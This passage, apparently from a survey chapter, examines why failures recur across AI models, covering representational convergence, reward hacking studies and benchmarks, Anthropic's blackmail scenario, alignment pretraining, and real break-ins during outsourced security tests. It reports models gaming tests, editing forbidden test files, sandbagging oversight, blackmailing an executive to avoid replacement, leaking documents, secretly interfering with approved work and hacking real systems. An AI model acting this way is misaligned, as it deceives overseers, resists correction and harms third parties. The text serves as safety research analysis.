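### The claim that models converge in general

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) had made the much broader proposal that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. The researchers also gave vision models pictures and language models the captions, and found that the language models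 that were better at predicting text had representations more similar to those of the vision models.

*Neighbour overlap* measures how similarly two models represent the same item. An item's nearest neighbours are the items a model represents as most similar to it, and the overlap is the share of those neighbours that the two models have in common. If a vision model's ten nearest neighbours for a photograph of a ferry include two of a language model's ten for its caption, the overlap is 0.2.

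One of Huh and colleagues' main arguments is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models trained on more tasks have fewer options. This is a constraint, although they also discuss "selective pressures" towards a shared representation. They add that if a best representation exists, larger models are more likely to be able to reach it.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) later questioned these measurements in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They examined another standard measure, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which calculates how similar each pair of inputs is within each model, then compares the two models' results. A score of 1 is a perfect match. Larger models score higher partly by chance, because they use more values to represent each input and have more layers to pick the best match from. The researchers estimated the chance level by shuffling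 which caption went with which picture. After they corrected for it, the correlation between CKA and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are close together, but not on the overall arrangement.

This conclusion is disputed. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two measures differ in what they compare, as well as in whether they cover near neighbours or the whole set. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found that correcting the best match among many layers can itself remove a trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend in corrected CKA kept its direction, so they consider overall convergence an open question.

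Neighbour overlap depends on the size of the collection searched. The original comparison of pictures and captions used only 1,024 pairs. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched among 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, both models may match a car with whatever other vehicle is available, whereas in a large one the vision model can find a car in the same pose and the language model a caption about the same make. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to ten neighbours covering a much shorter distance in a larger collection. This explanation is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' view that the models share broad categories but not fine detail, and they too found stable agreement when the number of neighbours grew with the collection.

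### Untrained models and different seeds

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems, and also compared untrained models with random weights. Surprisingly, the untrained models were more alike than the trained ones, with an average CKA of 0.864 against 0.612 and neighbour overlap of 0.592 against 0.435. They concluded that much of the similarity comes from shared architecture and that training drives models apart.

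Chance can't explain the neighbour overlap, because with five neighbours among 800 problems, unrelated models would overlap by less than 1%. More likely, an untrained network still passes on differences between its inputs, such as their length or repeated words, and networks of similar design do this in similar ways. A high raw score is therefore poor evidence that models have learned the same things. A lower score after training doesn't show that they have learned different things either, because models can learn mostly the same things and still become less alike than they were before training.

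The similarity Usama and Chang found between trained models also varied by layer and by problem difficulty. CKA was 0.875 in the layers before a classifier could predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in later layers. It was higher for problems that most models failed (0.897) than for those that most solved (0.830), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models converge on reality. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, which would fit the results on remainders. They proposed this explanation after seeing the data.

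Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, avoided measures of internal similarity by comparing models' predictions. They used five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with five versions of each that differed only in the random seed. If two versions give the next token *s* probabilities *p*(*s*) and *q*(*s*), their divergence is

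Σ *p*(*s*) ln(*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)),

which is 0 when all their probabilities are the same.

For about the first 16 training steps, every version gave all tokens roughly equal probability. By step 256 the versions had become more alike, as they learned how common each token is. They then grew apart until about step 2,000, while starting to use context, though all kept getting better at predicting text. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Versions agreed most on common tokens and on grammatical words such as "the". On rare tokens, they ended further apart than before training.

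This supports Usama and Chang's view that training can make models less alike while improving them. Untrained models are also an awkward baseline, since these were alike only because none of them favoured any token. The larger models' later convergence fits Huh and colleagues' hypothesis, though only up to 410 million parameters.

The critics' results weaken the case for the measures more than the case that models can converge. They leave little reason to believe in a single shared model of reality, but they don't count against convergence on particular traits. Separately trained models agree when the data or the task leaves few alternatives, as with common words and remainders after division by 10. The outcome can depend on the random seed when there are many alternatives, as with rare words and three-digit sums. A failure could be shared across models or depend on the seed, so each one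 needs its own test.

### The same design for a behavioural failure

Researchers could use Fu and colleagues' design to study why assistants give up correct answers when a user objects without giving a reason. They would first need to distinguish apologising for an answer from abandoning it, as with spikes and usable codes. An assistant might apologise for saying that a journey takes three hours, then still use three hours to calculate the arrival time. The test should therefore include a later step that depends on the answer, because counting apologies would not show whether the assistant had abandoned it.

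Researchers could then train several copies of a model on the same text, making one change to the text for each copy. For one copy, they would remove all exchanges in which a person backs down, to check for simple copying. For another, they would keep every objection but pair it with a reply from a different conversation, much as Fu and colleagues swapped numbers between documents.

An experiment like changing the number base would be to change how often objections are right. The person objecting would be right nine times in ten in one set of training conversations and one time in ten in another. If giving in is a constraint that comes from the statistics of conversation, models of several architectures should give in more often after training on the first set, even when nothing rewards agreement. A test for selection would start two runs from the same checkpoint and reward agreement in one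 and accuracy in the other. Blank and colleagues ran a partial version of this second test by reversing preference labels, as did Bhattacharjee and colleagues with paired rubrics. Each condition would need several random seeds, because models can behave differently even when only the seed differs.

The main obstacle to the experiment is model size. A model with 300 million parameters can learn remainders, but it may not converse well enough for its giving in to mean much. Starting from larger, already released base models would make the experiment affordable, but it could test only the effects of post-training, because the original training text would already have shaped every copy.

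## Gaming the reward in coding and other tasks

Outsiders can rarely see what a company's raters reward. But when a model learns to write code, the reward often comes from a program that tests its answers, and anyone with that program can check what earns a high score. *Reward hacking*, also called specification gaming, means earning a score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. Suppose a developer asks for a function that sorts names and rewards any code that passes tests on three lists. A model could earn the full reward with code that recognises those three lists but can't sort any others.

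METR is a research organisation that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks on their own. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) treats cheating on an evaluation as evidence about training, because a finished model receives no reward for passing a test, while similar behaviour was presumably rewarded during training.

### Cheating in models from several developers

METR's clearest examples of cheating came from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. On one large set of software tasks, METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs. On a second set, cheating was more than 43 times as common, and on one task o3 eventually cheated in every run. In the second set, the model could read the whole scoring program, which may explain some of the difference. METR saw similar behaviour in OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and concluded that the problem wasn't specific to one developer,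 though it had not measured how often the different models cheated.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) compared models directly on programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. They altered the tests to contradict the written instructions, told the models to follow the instructions, and counted every pass as cheating. On 349 tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%.

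The three rates are close, but the models cheated in different ways. GPT-5 and o3 used four methods, each in more than 14% of their successful cheats. The Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in over 79% of cases, although the instructions forbade it. Burrowing rodents likewise evolved different ways to dig. The difference in methods counts against the idea that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models picked up the same tricks from one source.

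The rates depend heavily on the test. On a set of shorter programming puzzles, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%, while o3 still cheated 33% of the time. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for human help on the software projects, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Opus 4.1's changed much less. In METR's experiments, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. It planned to cheat in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% when asked not to cheat and 95% when asked to use only the methods the task's designer intended. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces these figures. Each prompt had 20 runs, so the differences between prompts could easily be chance.

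Models also hack rewards outside programming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings, five of which involve no programming. In one, a customer-service assistant can improve its ratings by not sending the feedback link to angry customers. In another, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. Every frontier model tested gamed the score at least some of the time in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet was one of the models METR had singled out, and it cheated more on the impossible tasks than Anthropic's later models. As with sycophancy, a model's rank depends on the test. But three groups of researchers have found the behaviour using different tests, so a shared test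 can't fully explain it.

Cheating can also make a test useless for its original purpose. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable. OpenAI had the right to approve the report before publication, though METR writes that the review didn't change its conclusions.

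### Systems that never read human text

Systems trained without language are an outgroup for this case because they can't have learned to cheat by reading about people cheating. Yet some of them gamed their scores long before anyone built a chat assistant.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for making progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020) explains that the points for targets, meant to guide the agent along the course, had made circling the best strategy.

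Digital evolution provides examples that don't involve reinforcement learning. Researchers copy computer programs with random changes and keep the ones that do best on a *fitness function*, an automatic score for whatever they hope to evolve. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of unexpected results. In some, the fitness function rewarded something other than what the researchers wanted, and in others, programs exploited unknown bugs. In a 1998 case that Zhong and colleagues cite, programs that had been evolved to control an aircraft's landing produced a force so large that the simulator recorded it as zero, which earned a perfect score.

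This rules out human text as a necessary cause. The boat agent and the aircraft programs could not have learned to cheat from forum posts or another company's assistant, and they didn't share a base model. But like language models, they were produced by a process that made high-scoring behaviour more common, and the score could be earned in the wrong way.

The outgroup can't show how often this happens. Lehman and colleagues chose their accounts from 90 submissions and call them a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody recorded how many evolved programs did the intended task despite a faulty fitness function. There are also fewer well-known cases than the number of papers suggests, because the same boat-racing example appears in METR's report, Rogero's survey and much of the other literature.

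"Gaming a score" also covers a broad range of cases, which may be no more alike than white fur and white feathers. The boat agent did not know that people wanted it to finish the race. When METR asked o3 whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, it answered "no" 10 times out of 10. Older systems like the boat agent therefore help explain why a model finds and repeats an unintended way to score, but not why it does so when it can tell that the user would object.

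People are a useful comparison because they have read plenty about cheating but have not been trained on thousands of automatically scored tasks. METR paid its human testers for good scores and knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. But people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and METR saw this on rare occasions.

### Why almost any score can be gamed

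A mathematical result in the 2022 paper *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* makes it less surprising that these cases come from such different systems. The paper calls a score *hackable* if some change in behaviour would raise the score while lowering the true value of the results. If a system can choose its actions with any probabilities, every score is hackable unless it never varies or is equivalent to the true value.

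This applies even to a score that ranks all possible results correctly. Suppose a complete repair of a program is worth 1 and scores 1, a partial repair is worth 0.5 but scores 0.8, and no repair is worth 0 and scores 0. A model that always makes partial repairs has an average score of 0.8 and an average value of 0.5. A model that makes a complete repair 70% of the time, and otherwise does nothing, averages 0.7 on both. Training on the score would favour the first model, although its work is worth less.

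The result concerns what is possible, not what a trained system will do. It also depends on the range of behaviours available, and the same paper finds that useful unhackable scores always exist for some limited sets of them. But it helps explain why developers with nothing else in common could all end up with rewards that can be gamed. Gaming differs from constraint because it spreads only if training rewards it, so a loophole that no model ever finds has no effect on behaviour.

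### Before and after reinforcement learning

If reward produces gaming, models should game tasks more after reinforcement learning than before it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested four pairs of open models from DeepSeek, Mistral, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI. In each pair, the developer had made the second model by training the first to reason. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. All four developers had trained on maths and coding problems with automatic checks, so gaming increased most in settings like those used in training.

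The four pairs aren't fully independent. The smallest increase was in the Allen Institute's OLMo 3, whose starting model had already been trained on example answers written by DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ, the trained models in two of the other pairs. The starting model may therefore have picked up some of their behavior before its own reinforcement learning began. Among the other three pairs, the smallest increase was 56%.

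Part of the increase may come from greater ability, since some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also can't tell whether training rewarded similar exploits or only taught a style of reasoning that makes such exploits easier to find. Other evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. Rogero cites one report in which they generally did, except for OpenAI's, and a benchmark on which more capable models cheated less.

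In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that could be completed honestly but also offered shortcuts. The table shows two models from each developer. Thaman classes the second as shaped more by reinforcement learning for reasoning.

| Developer | Model | Cheating on standard tasks (%) | Cheating on harder versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
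| OpenAI | o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9 | 8.2 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

The DeepSeek pair is the most informative because both models come from the same base model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from that base, without SFT, so R1-Zero can't have learned to cheat from example answers written by other assistants. V3's post-training consisted mainly of SFT. But Thaman didn't test the base model, so the gap between the two models could mean that reinforcement learning increased cheating, that SFT reduced it, or both.

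The other pairs are weaker evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its lower rate may reflect changes Anthropic made in response to earlier cheating. The smallest percentages also need caution. Thaman describes testing each model on 10 versions of each six-step family of tasks, or 60 scored steps per family, plus a few longer chains. One exploit would be more than 1% of these steps, yet V3's reported rate for one family is 0.4%.

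All 13 models cheated more on the harder versions. Those versions took more work to solve honestly, but the shortcuts were unchanged, which suggests that models cheat more when the honest solution takes more effort. Zhong and colleagues found the opposite, with more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks. Their tasks had no honest solution that could become harder, and a complicated project may take longer to understand even if a model is only trying to pass the tests.

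Testing models during training would provide better evidence than comparing finished models. Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI. The researchers trained versions of o3 on statements about what users, developers and the automatic grader wanted, then tested the model when these conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader, and more so later in training. Selection by the grader would produce this result, but the experiment covered only one model from one developer.

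### Closing the loophole

Removing opportunities to cheat greatly reduces cheating. Thaman restricted which files the models could read and made the checks stricter, and the average cheating rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The models' success rate barely changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating on the impossible tasks fell almost to zero, but the models also did worse on the ordinary versions.

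These changes affected finished models, so they don't test selection. A model that has no opportunity to cheat can still have the tendency. To test whether reward creates that tendency, researchers have to close the loophole during training and then look for cheating in a setting where it is still possible.

Alibaba's Qwen team trained a coding model with and without a filter that blocked known ways of looking up the answers. The models tried other commands to get around the filter. Rogero presents the resulting training curves as evidence that successful cheating reinforces itself. But the curves show scores on a coding benchmark, which can rise because a model cheats more or because it writes better code.

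In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues published an Anthropic study of a model that had learned to hack its reward during reinforcement learning on coding tasks like those used to train Anthropic's products. According to Rogero's summary, learning to cheat greatly increased deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Later training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from ordinary chats but not from more complex tasks. The bad behaviour was a side effect of learning to cheat, much as the salamanders' webbed feet were a side effect of becoming small. If two companies' models both deceive their users, it may be because both companies accidentally rewarded cheating on code, even if neither rewarded deception.

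The researchers had more success when they told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable. The exploits still earned reward, but the harmful side effects were smaller. What a model learns from a reward therefore depends partly on how training presents the rewarded behaviour. Nobody yet understands well why this works, and later research has found gaps in the protection.

### Learning to cheat from documents

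Text can still influence how often a model cheats. Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in early 2025 in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two large collections of documents, one describing Claude as a model that often hacked its reward and the other as a model that never did. Both discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. The researchers then further trained several base models on one collection or the other.

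In the largest model of one series, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the documents about cheating and fell to 3.5% after the documents about honesty. In a small Claude model, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set and fell to 2.9% after the second. Two of the other models each showed no response to one of the sets. The measure was loose and counted faults such as an exaggerated product review. Outright tampering with a test was much rarer. The small Claude model attempted it in 0.09% of cases after the documents about cheating, compared with 0.02% without any documents.

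This is direct evidence of borrowing, because text alone changed the behaviour in both directions. The documents about cheating also made the model more sycophantic about politics. But the researchers used about 92 million and 150 million tokens of text on a single theme, far more concentrated than anything in an ordinary corpus. They asked readers to treat the results as preliminary. Realistic post-training removed the test tampering and weakened the other effects.

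Hu and colleagues also trained models with a simple form of reinforcement learning that encouraged cheating. All of them cheated more afterwards, whichever documents they had been trained on. Those trained on documents about Claude cheating reasoned about maximising reward considerably more often than the others, although ordinary fine-tuning had hidden this difference before the reinforcement learning began.

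Training text and reward can therefore work together, as in parallel selection on inherited variation. Selection acts on the answers a model already gives, so a small difference in how often models cheat at the start can become a large one. Suppose reinforcement learning multiplied the weight of test tampering by 500 relative to honest answers. In the idealised model of training, a starting rate of 0.02% would grow to about 9%, and a starting rate of 0.09% to about 31%. Shared web pages about AI models that cheat could help explain why several companies' models cheat at high rates, even though those pages had almost no visible effect on the base models.

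Models can also copy behavior that reward training produced in other models. Rogero retells OpenAI's account of how several of its models came to mention goblins and gremlins constantly. A reward model meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. OpenAI then used some of those answers to fine-tune new models, which picked up the habit. A reward exploit could spread in the same way, and could reach another company's models if that company trained on the answers.

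### A stronger case than sycophancy

Developers might also get the same faulty tasks from one source. If a supplier sold three companies a set of coding problems with a weak test, all three would reward the same exploit. This would still be common selection, because each company's training would make the exploit more frequent, but the weak test would have a single origin, like the stickleback variant that most low-armour populations share. The three models would be three trials of how training responds to that flaw, but only one trial of whether developers' rewards tend to have flaws.

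Outside researchers can't tell how many separate origins the cheating has without seeing the training tasks, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues couldn't see those of the frontier models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models cheat in different ways, which is some evidence against a single source. The older cases are better evidence, because a boat-racing game and an aircraft simulator contained separate mistakes by people who weren't buying from the same supplier.

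Even with this uncertainty, reward hacking is better evidence for common selection than sycophancy is. Common selection for sycophancy requires raters to prefer agreement, but their preferences vary between datasets and kinds of request. An automatic test rewards every successful exploit, because an exploit is by definition something the test scores highly. The evidence from stages of training is also more consistent for reward hacking. Reinforcement learning increased it in all four pairs of open models, whereas preference optimization made some models more sycophantic and others less. Sycophancy also has no obvious outgroup, because systems without language can't be sycophantic.

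Experiments have tested the role of selection more directly for sycophancy than for reward hacking. Researchers have reversed the preference labels on the same answers, and have trained matched pairs of models with opposing rubrics, and the models' agreement with users changed as expected if selection causes it. The closest equivalent for reward hacking would be to train two copies of a model on the same coding tasks, one with the loopholes open and one with them closed, and then give both new tasks with loopholes. Several developers would have to do this with their own models and tasks before the result could explain why reward hacking recurs across companies.

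## Blackmail and break-ins in shared tests

Researchers have found reward hacking with several different tests, so no single test can account for it. But the best-known evidence that AI models will blackmail people comes from one study, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Anthropic put 16 models from seven developers through the same fictional scenario, and 15 of them chose blackmail at least some of the time.

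### An office with few ways out

In the scenario, the model plays Alex, an AI system that oversees a company's email and can send messages without approval. Its instructions give it the goal of serving American interests. It learns from the emails that the company is adopting a more global outlook and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, will replace it that afternoon with a system that shares the new aims. It also learns that Kyle is having an affair, though nobody asks it to use this to threaten him.

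The researchers deliberately ruled out the alternatives by writing emails which implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. They had also repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models, Sonnet 3.6 and Opus 4, more likely to misbehave.

They then varied the motive. In one version the model had no assigned goal, and its replacement had the same priorities as the company and the model. To test a conflict of goals without any threat, they used a different scenario in which the emails guaranteed that the model would stay in place, and a rival firm that shared the model's goal asked it for confidential military blueprints. The table shows how often ten of the models did harm, as a percentage of 100 runs.

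| Model | Blackmail, with goal conflict and threat | Blackmail, with threat only | Leaking, with goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87 | 63 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 0 | 76 |
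| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 44 |

When the researchers removed both motives, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak came in a single Llama run. So knowing about the affair and having an email account were not enough to produce blackmail.

The 16 models amount to far fewer than 16 independent cases because Anthropic made seven of them. But models from the same developer could behave very differently, as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did, which suggests that the scenario alone did not determine the outcome.

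Models with the same headline rate can also differ in what triggers the behaviour. GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta both blackmailed Kyle in 80% of runs when given both motives. Without the goal conflict, GPT-4.1 never did, while Grok still did in about half its runs. This makes it less likely that a shared disposition explains both 80% figures.

Low rates also call for caution. Llama 4 Maverick never blackmailed Kyle under the original prompt, but did so in 12% of runs after the researchers added a little to it. They had tuned their prompts on Claude and hadn't searched for wording that worked especially well on other companies' models, so it is striking that the prompts worked as well as they did on Gemini.

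### Goals, stories and missing exits

One reading is that the models pursued a goal and worked out that blackmail would serve it. Much of their written reasoning fits this, although such reasoning may not reflect what causes a model's actions. Claude Opus 4 also leaked documents under all eight goals the researchers tried, including directly opposed ones. The rate ranged from 2%, when the goal was to put ethical principles first, to 84%, when it was to protect individual autonomy.

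Some models used blackmail even when they had no assigned goal, so loyalty to a goal can't explain those cases. A wish to survive could explain them, and in some runs the model cited self-preservation. In others, it doubted the claim that its replacement had the same priorities, or assumed that losing such a useful system must be bad for the company.

A second explanation, which The Next Web (2026) describes as the simplest, is that the scenario resembled many stories about a cornered AI and the model continued it as its training text would have. Anthropic's control runs can't distinguish this imitation from goal pursuit, because removing the threat also removes the resemblance to those stories.

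The scenario might also push models towards blackmail. Anthropic acknowledges that it forced a choice between failure and harm, and that putting so many important facts close together may have created a "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright's rule that a gun on stage should eventually go off. A model may use the affair because the prompt makes it look important. But the model could always have accepted its replacement, so the lack of other options better explains why it chose blackmail than why it misbehaved at all.

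Anthropic also added a notice telling Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. In 500 runs, the model said the situation was real 21.4% of the time and blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of those runs. It said the situation was a test 64.8% of the time and blackmailed him in 6.5% of those runs. This is evidence against the idea that models misbehave only because they recognise a harmless fiction. But the researchers didn't control which conclusion the model reached, and the model might also be more likely to call the situation real when its reasoning leads towards blackmail.

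The notice itself seems to have had a large effect. The model reached no conclusion in the remaining 13.8% of runs. Even if it blackmailed Kyle in all of these, the overall rate would be only about 30%, compared with at least 86% without the notice. An explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced blackmail from 96% to 37%. A few added lines could therefore prevent most of the blackmail, whether or not they prohibited it.

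### Changing what models read about AI

If models learn to misbehave from stories about AI, changing those stories should change their behaviour. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from similar text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two learned from ordinary text with about 1% model-written documents mixed in, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

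The researchers then gave each base model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was harmful or deceptive. They had written the extra documents to match 2,671 of these scenarios, and kept the rest to check whether any effect extended beyond the matched ones. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action.

| Training text | Matched questions (%) | Other questions (%) |
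|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the documents about badly behaved AI moved the model only from slightly below chance to about chance. They had no effect on the other questions. The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, which carried over to the other questions. The same models from several developers wrote both sets of documents, so hidden traits of those models are unlikely to explain the difference in effect.

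Removing discussion of AI from the training data is a better test of the imitation reading, because an ordinary corpus already contains such discussion. Removing it lowered the rate of bad choices by 14 percentage points, to 31%, on the matched questions and by 18 points, to 22%, on the others, so text about AI doesn't account for all of the model's bad choices. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, and the models were too small to attempt a task like Alex's.

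Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same SFT and DPO, then tested them with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 34% of the time on the matched questions, against 9% for the one trained on documents about well-behaved AI. Unexpectedly, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI did better than the ordinary one after this post-training, reversing their earlier order. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to train away. If so, training on more stories about evil AI wouldn't necessarily produce a worse assistant.

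### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic later looked for the cause in its own training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three possible causes: training meant to make Claude behave well had rewarded the wrong thing, other training had affected this behaviour unintentionally, or safety training had left a gap. They favour the third. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all the safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. They argue that in a situation like Alex's, the model fell back on what its base model had learned about AI characters.

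One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. That experiment tested for sabotage of cancer research, not blackmail, but the AI in the original blackmail scenario also had another name. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories about admirable AI systems and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave. With enough of this material, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

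In a statement in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic went further and named internet text about evil, self-preserving AI as the original source of the behaviour. This is plausible, but the success of a remedy doesn't show what caused the problem. Kutasov and colleagues reduced misbehaviour nearly to zero by training on a small set of chats in which the *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. This worked without replacing any stories about AI, so the result fits a gap in safety training at least as well as it fits the influence of evil characters in fiction.

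If Anthropic is right on both points, the failures could recur across companies partly because of borrowing, from stories in shared web text, and partly because every company's safety training had the same gap. Kutasov and colleagues could examine only Anthropic's training, so the gap at other companies is a guess.

### Newer models and new scenarios

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 0% blackmail rate on the blackmail test. *Teaching Claude why*, as quoted by skybrian, reports the same result for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5. But a perfect score on a well-known test is weak evidence that a model has lost the underlying disposition. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios that resembled the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Newer models may also have been trained on descriptions of the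 scenario, so Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models pretrained before it was published.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in new scenarios, with 20 runs for each model. In one scenario, an AI research assistant objects to an experiment that its team has approved. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 runs and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 in one, while the other ten models never did. Many of those ten interfered openly, by pausing the work or changing files and telling the team.

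In another scenario, a company founder wants help hiding a suspicious payment. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, Claude Opus 4.8 in one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Different models misbehaved most in each scenario. Lynch and colleagues warn that they developed each scenario against particular models, so some of the differences may come from how the scenarios were developed. A shared test can exaggerate the differences between models as well as their similarities.

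### Break-ins at one testing company

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three such cases, each with a different Claude model and a different organisation. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside testing company, provided the environment. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

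The other companies gave very similar accounts. OpenAI said that Irregular had been running its tests too, and that a misconfiguration had let models reach the public internet. Meta gave the same reason and named the same partner after one of its models hacked another company (Reuters, 2026). According to a news report that Willison (2026) quotes, Google confirmed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, also in a test that Irregular ran. Irregular acknowledges in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that internet access "was unintentionally made available" in a few cases.

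Four developers reported at least eight break-ins in total, all in tests run by one operator. Anthropic and OpenAI may even have used the same exercise, because in a case from each, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. The open connection is a shared flaw, like the weak coding test that one supplier sells to three companies, so it doesn't show that testing environments in general are badly sealed. The break-ins provide at most four independent trials, one per developer, of what models do in a badly sealed environment.

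It is also unclear how often models had this opportunity and didn't take it. Anthropic found the break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but didn't report how many of the 141,006 had a working connection. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* points out that Irregular hasn't published a total number of incidents.

Unlike Alex, these models had instructions to break in. Anthropic calls its cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the instructions support it. The models' behavior after they had signs that a target was real still needs explaining.

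The three Claude models behaved differently after the same mistake by the operator. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system but carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility early, then wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model eventually concluded that its target was real and stopped. The runs used different exercises, so Anthropic is right to be cautious about treating this as evidence that newer models behave better.

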